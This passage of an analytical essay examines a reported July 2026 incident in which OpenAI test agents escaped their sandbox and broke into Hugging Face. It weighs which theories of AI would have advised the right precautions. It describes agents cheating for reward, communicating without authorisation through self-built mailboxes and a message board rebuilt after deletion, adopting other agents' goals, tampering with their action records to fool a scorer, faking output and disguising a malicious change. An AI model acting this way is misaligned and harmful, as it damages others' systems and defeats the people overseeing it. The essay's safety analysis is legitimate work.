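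But human failure doesn't fully explain the intrusion either. OpenAI had put the agents in a sandbox, and they got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI exaggerated its models' powers for publicity. Better security would probably have prevented this attack, but how much security is enough depends on how hard the agents will look for a way out.

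In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls used in its products could cut the agents' tendency to compromise other systems by a factor of more than 100. A 100-fold cut would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent could post a stolen password for others to use. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but this may be optimistic because it improved its monitoring with hindsight.

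### What each view would have advised

A theory of what AI systems are should be judged partly by the precautions it suggests before anything goes wrong. Researchers at Hugging Face proposed one such precaution seventeen months before the intrusion. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued that risks to people increase with the amount of control a user gives up to an agent. Their argument does not depend on whether an agent has goals of its own.

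The table compares this with the other views. Seth and the Social Europe author wrote after the event, so their advice is inferred from what they said then.

| View | Advice before July 2026 | How far it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Models are a cultural technology (Farrell and colleagues) | Regulate how companies use and profit from human knowledge | Little, since it treats runaway agents as a distraction |
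| Agents are software without experience (Seth) | Use strong sandboxes and proper test procedures | A good deal, though it gives no reason to expect agents to cooperate in escaping |
| Agents are instruments that serve people's goals (Social Europe) | Define goals and limits carefully and hold the operators responsible | Partly, since the limits were clear and the agents broke them |
| Risk rises with the control people give up (Mitchell and colleagues) | Keep people able to limit and stop agents | A good deal, especially after the June alert |
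| Capable agents pursue goals persistently | Expect agents to look for ways round rules, avoid impossible tasks, monitor reasoning and stop at the first sign of escape | Most, if the company had acted on it |

Neither Gopnik nor Melanie Mitchell appears to have written about the incident, but some of their earlier ideas help explain it. The agents organised themselves much as people in an office do, with owners, deadlines and mailboxes, which fits the view that models reproduce human culture. The mailboxes also illustrate Gopnik's distinction between transmission and finding out. Two agents invented them separately within about five hours, and a third later read a mailbox and copied the idea. But the agents also discovered software flaws that nobody had written about, which a library could not have supplied.

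In 2023 Mitchell found that a person had suggested the plan credited to GPT-4 in the CAPTCHA story. Any investigator should check whether a person suggested the plan, but in this case no person proposed attacking Hugging Face.

The cultural view was less useful as a guide to danger. Shalizi had compared uncontrollable models to library catalogues running wild, but no catalogue has ever broken into a company's network, as OpenAI's agents did. The 2025 *Science* article was about models, most of which were not running in loops with tools, and it is fair to say that companies still choose how to use them. But a security manager who followed the article's advice about what to worry about would have had less reason to ask whether a model could escape from a test.

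Resisting anthropomorphism may have hidden the danger mainly by suggesting that a system without desires will not try to get out. That would have been wrong. Agents tried to get out because the way to pass seemed to be outside. OpenAI blames four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of other agents' goals. A system can show all four without having come up with any goal itself.

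### Hiding from the scorer and hiding from people

Whether agents have lasting goals of their own matters more for a different danger, that they will deliberately deceive the people in charge of them. The findings on this danger are mildly reassuring. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, but the reasoning Wijk and colleagues found was always about fooling the automated scorer. They saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid human notice, mostly at Hugging Face, where one agent gave a malicious change a harmless description.

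This is what one would expect of agents that cared only about their score, since a person who plays no part in the scoring is irrelevant to them. However, the skill does not depend on the audience. At least 96 transcripts contained some faked output, all of it small tests that were easy to spot. If a future task rewarded an agent for avoiding human attention, the agent could use the same skill to do so.

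The message board also continued without any single agent wanting to survive. The agent that started it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. After OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July, new agents built another within two days, because training had strengthened the habit. Many of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, but others were attacking OpenAI's own systems a day later. A test of whether one agent tries to avoid being switched off would have missed this, because what persisted was a shared project.
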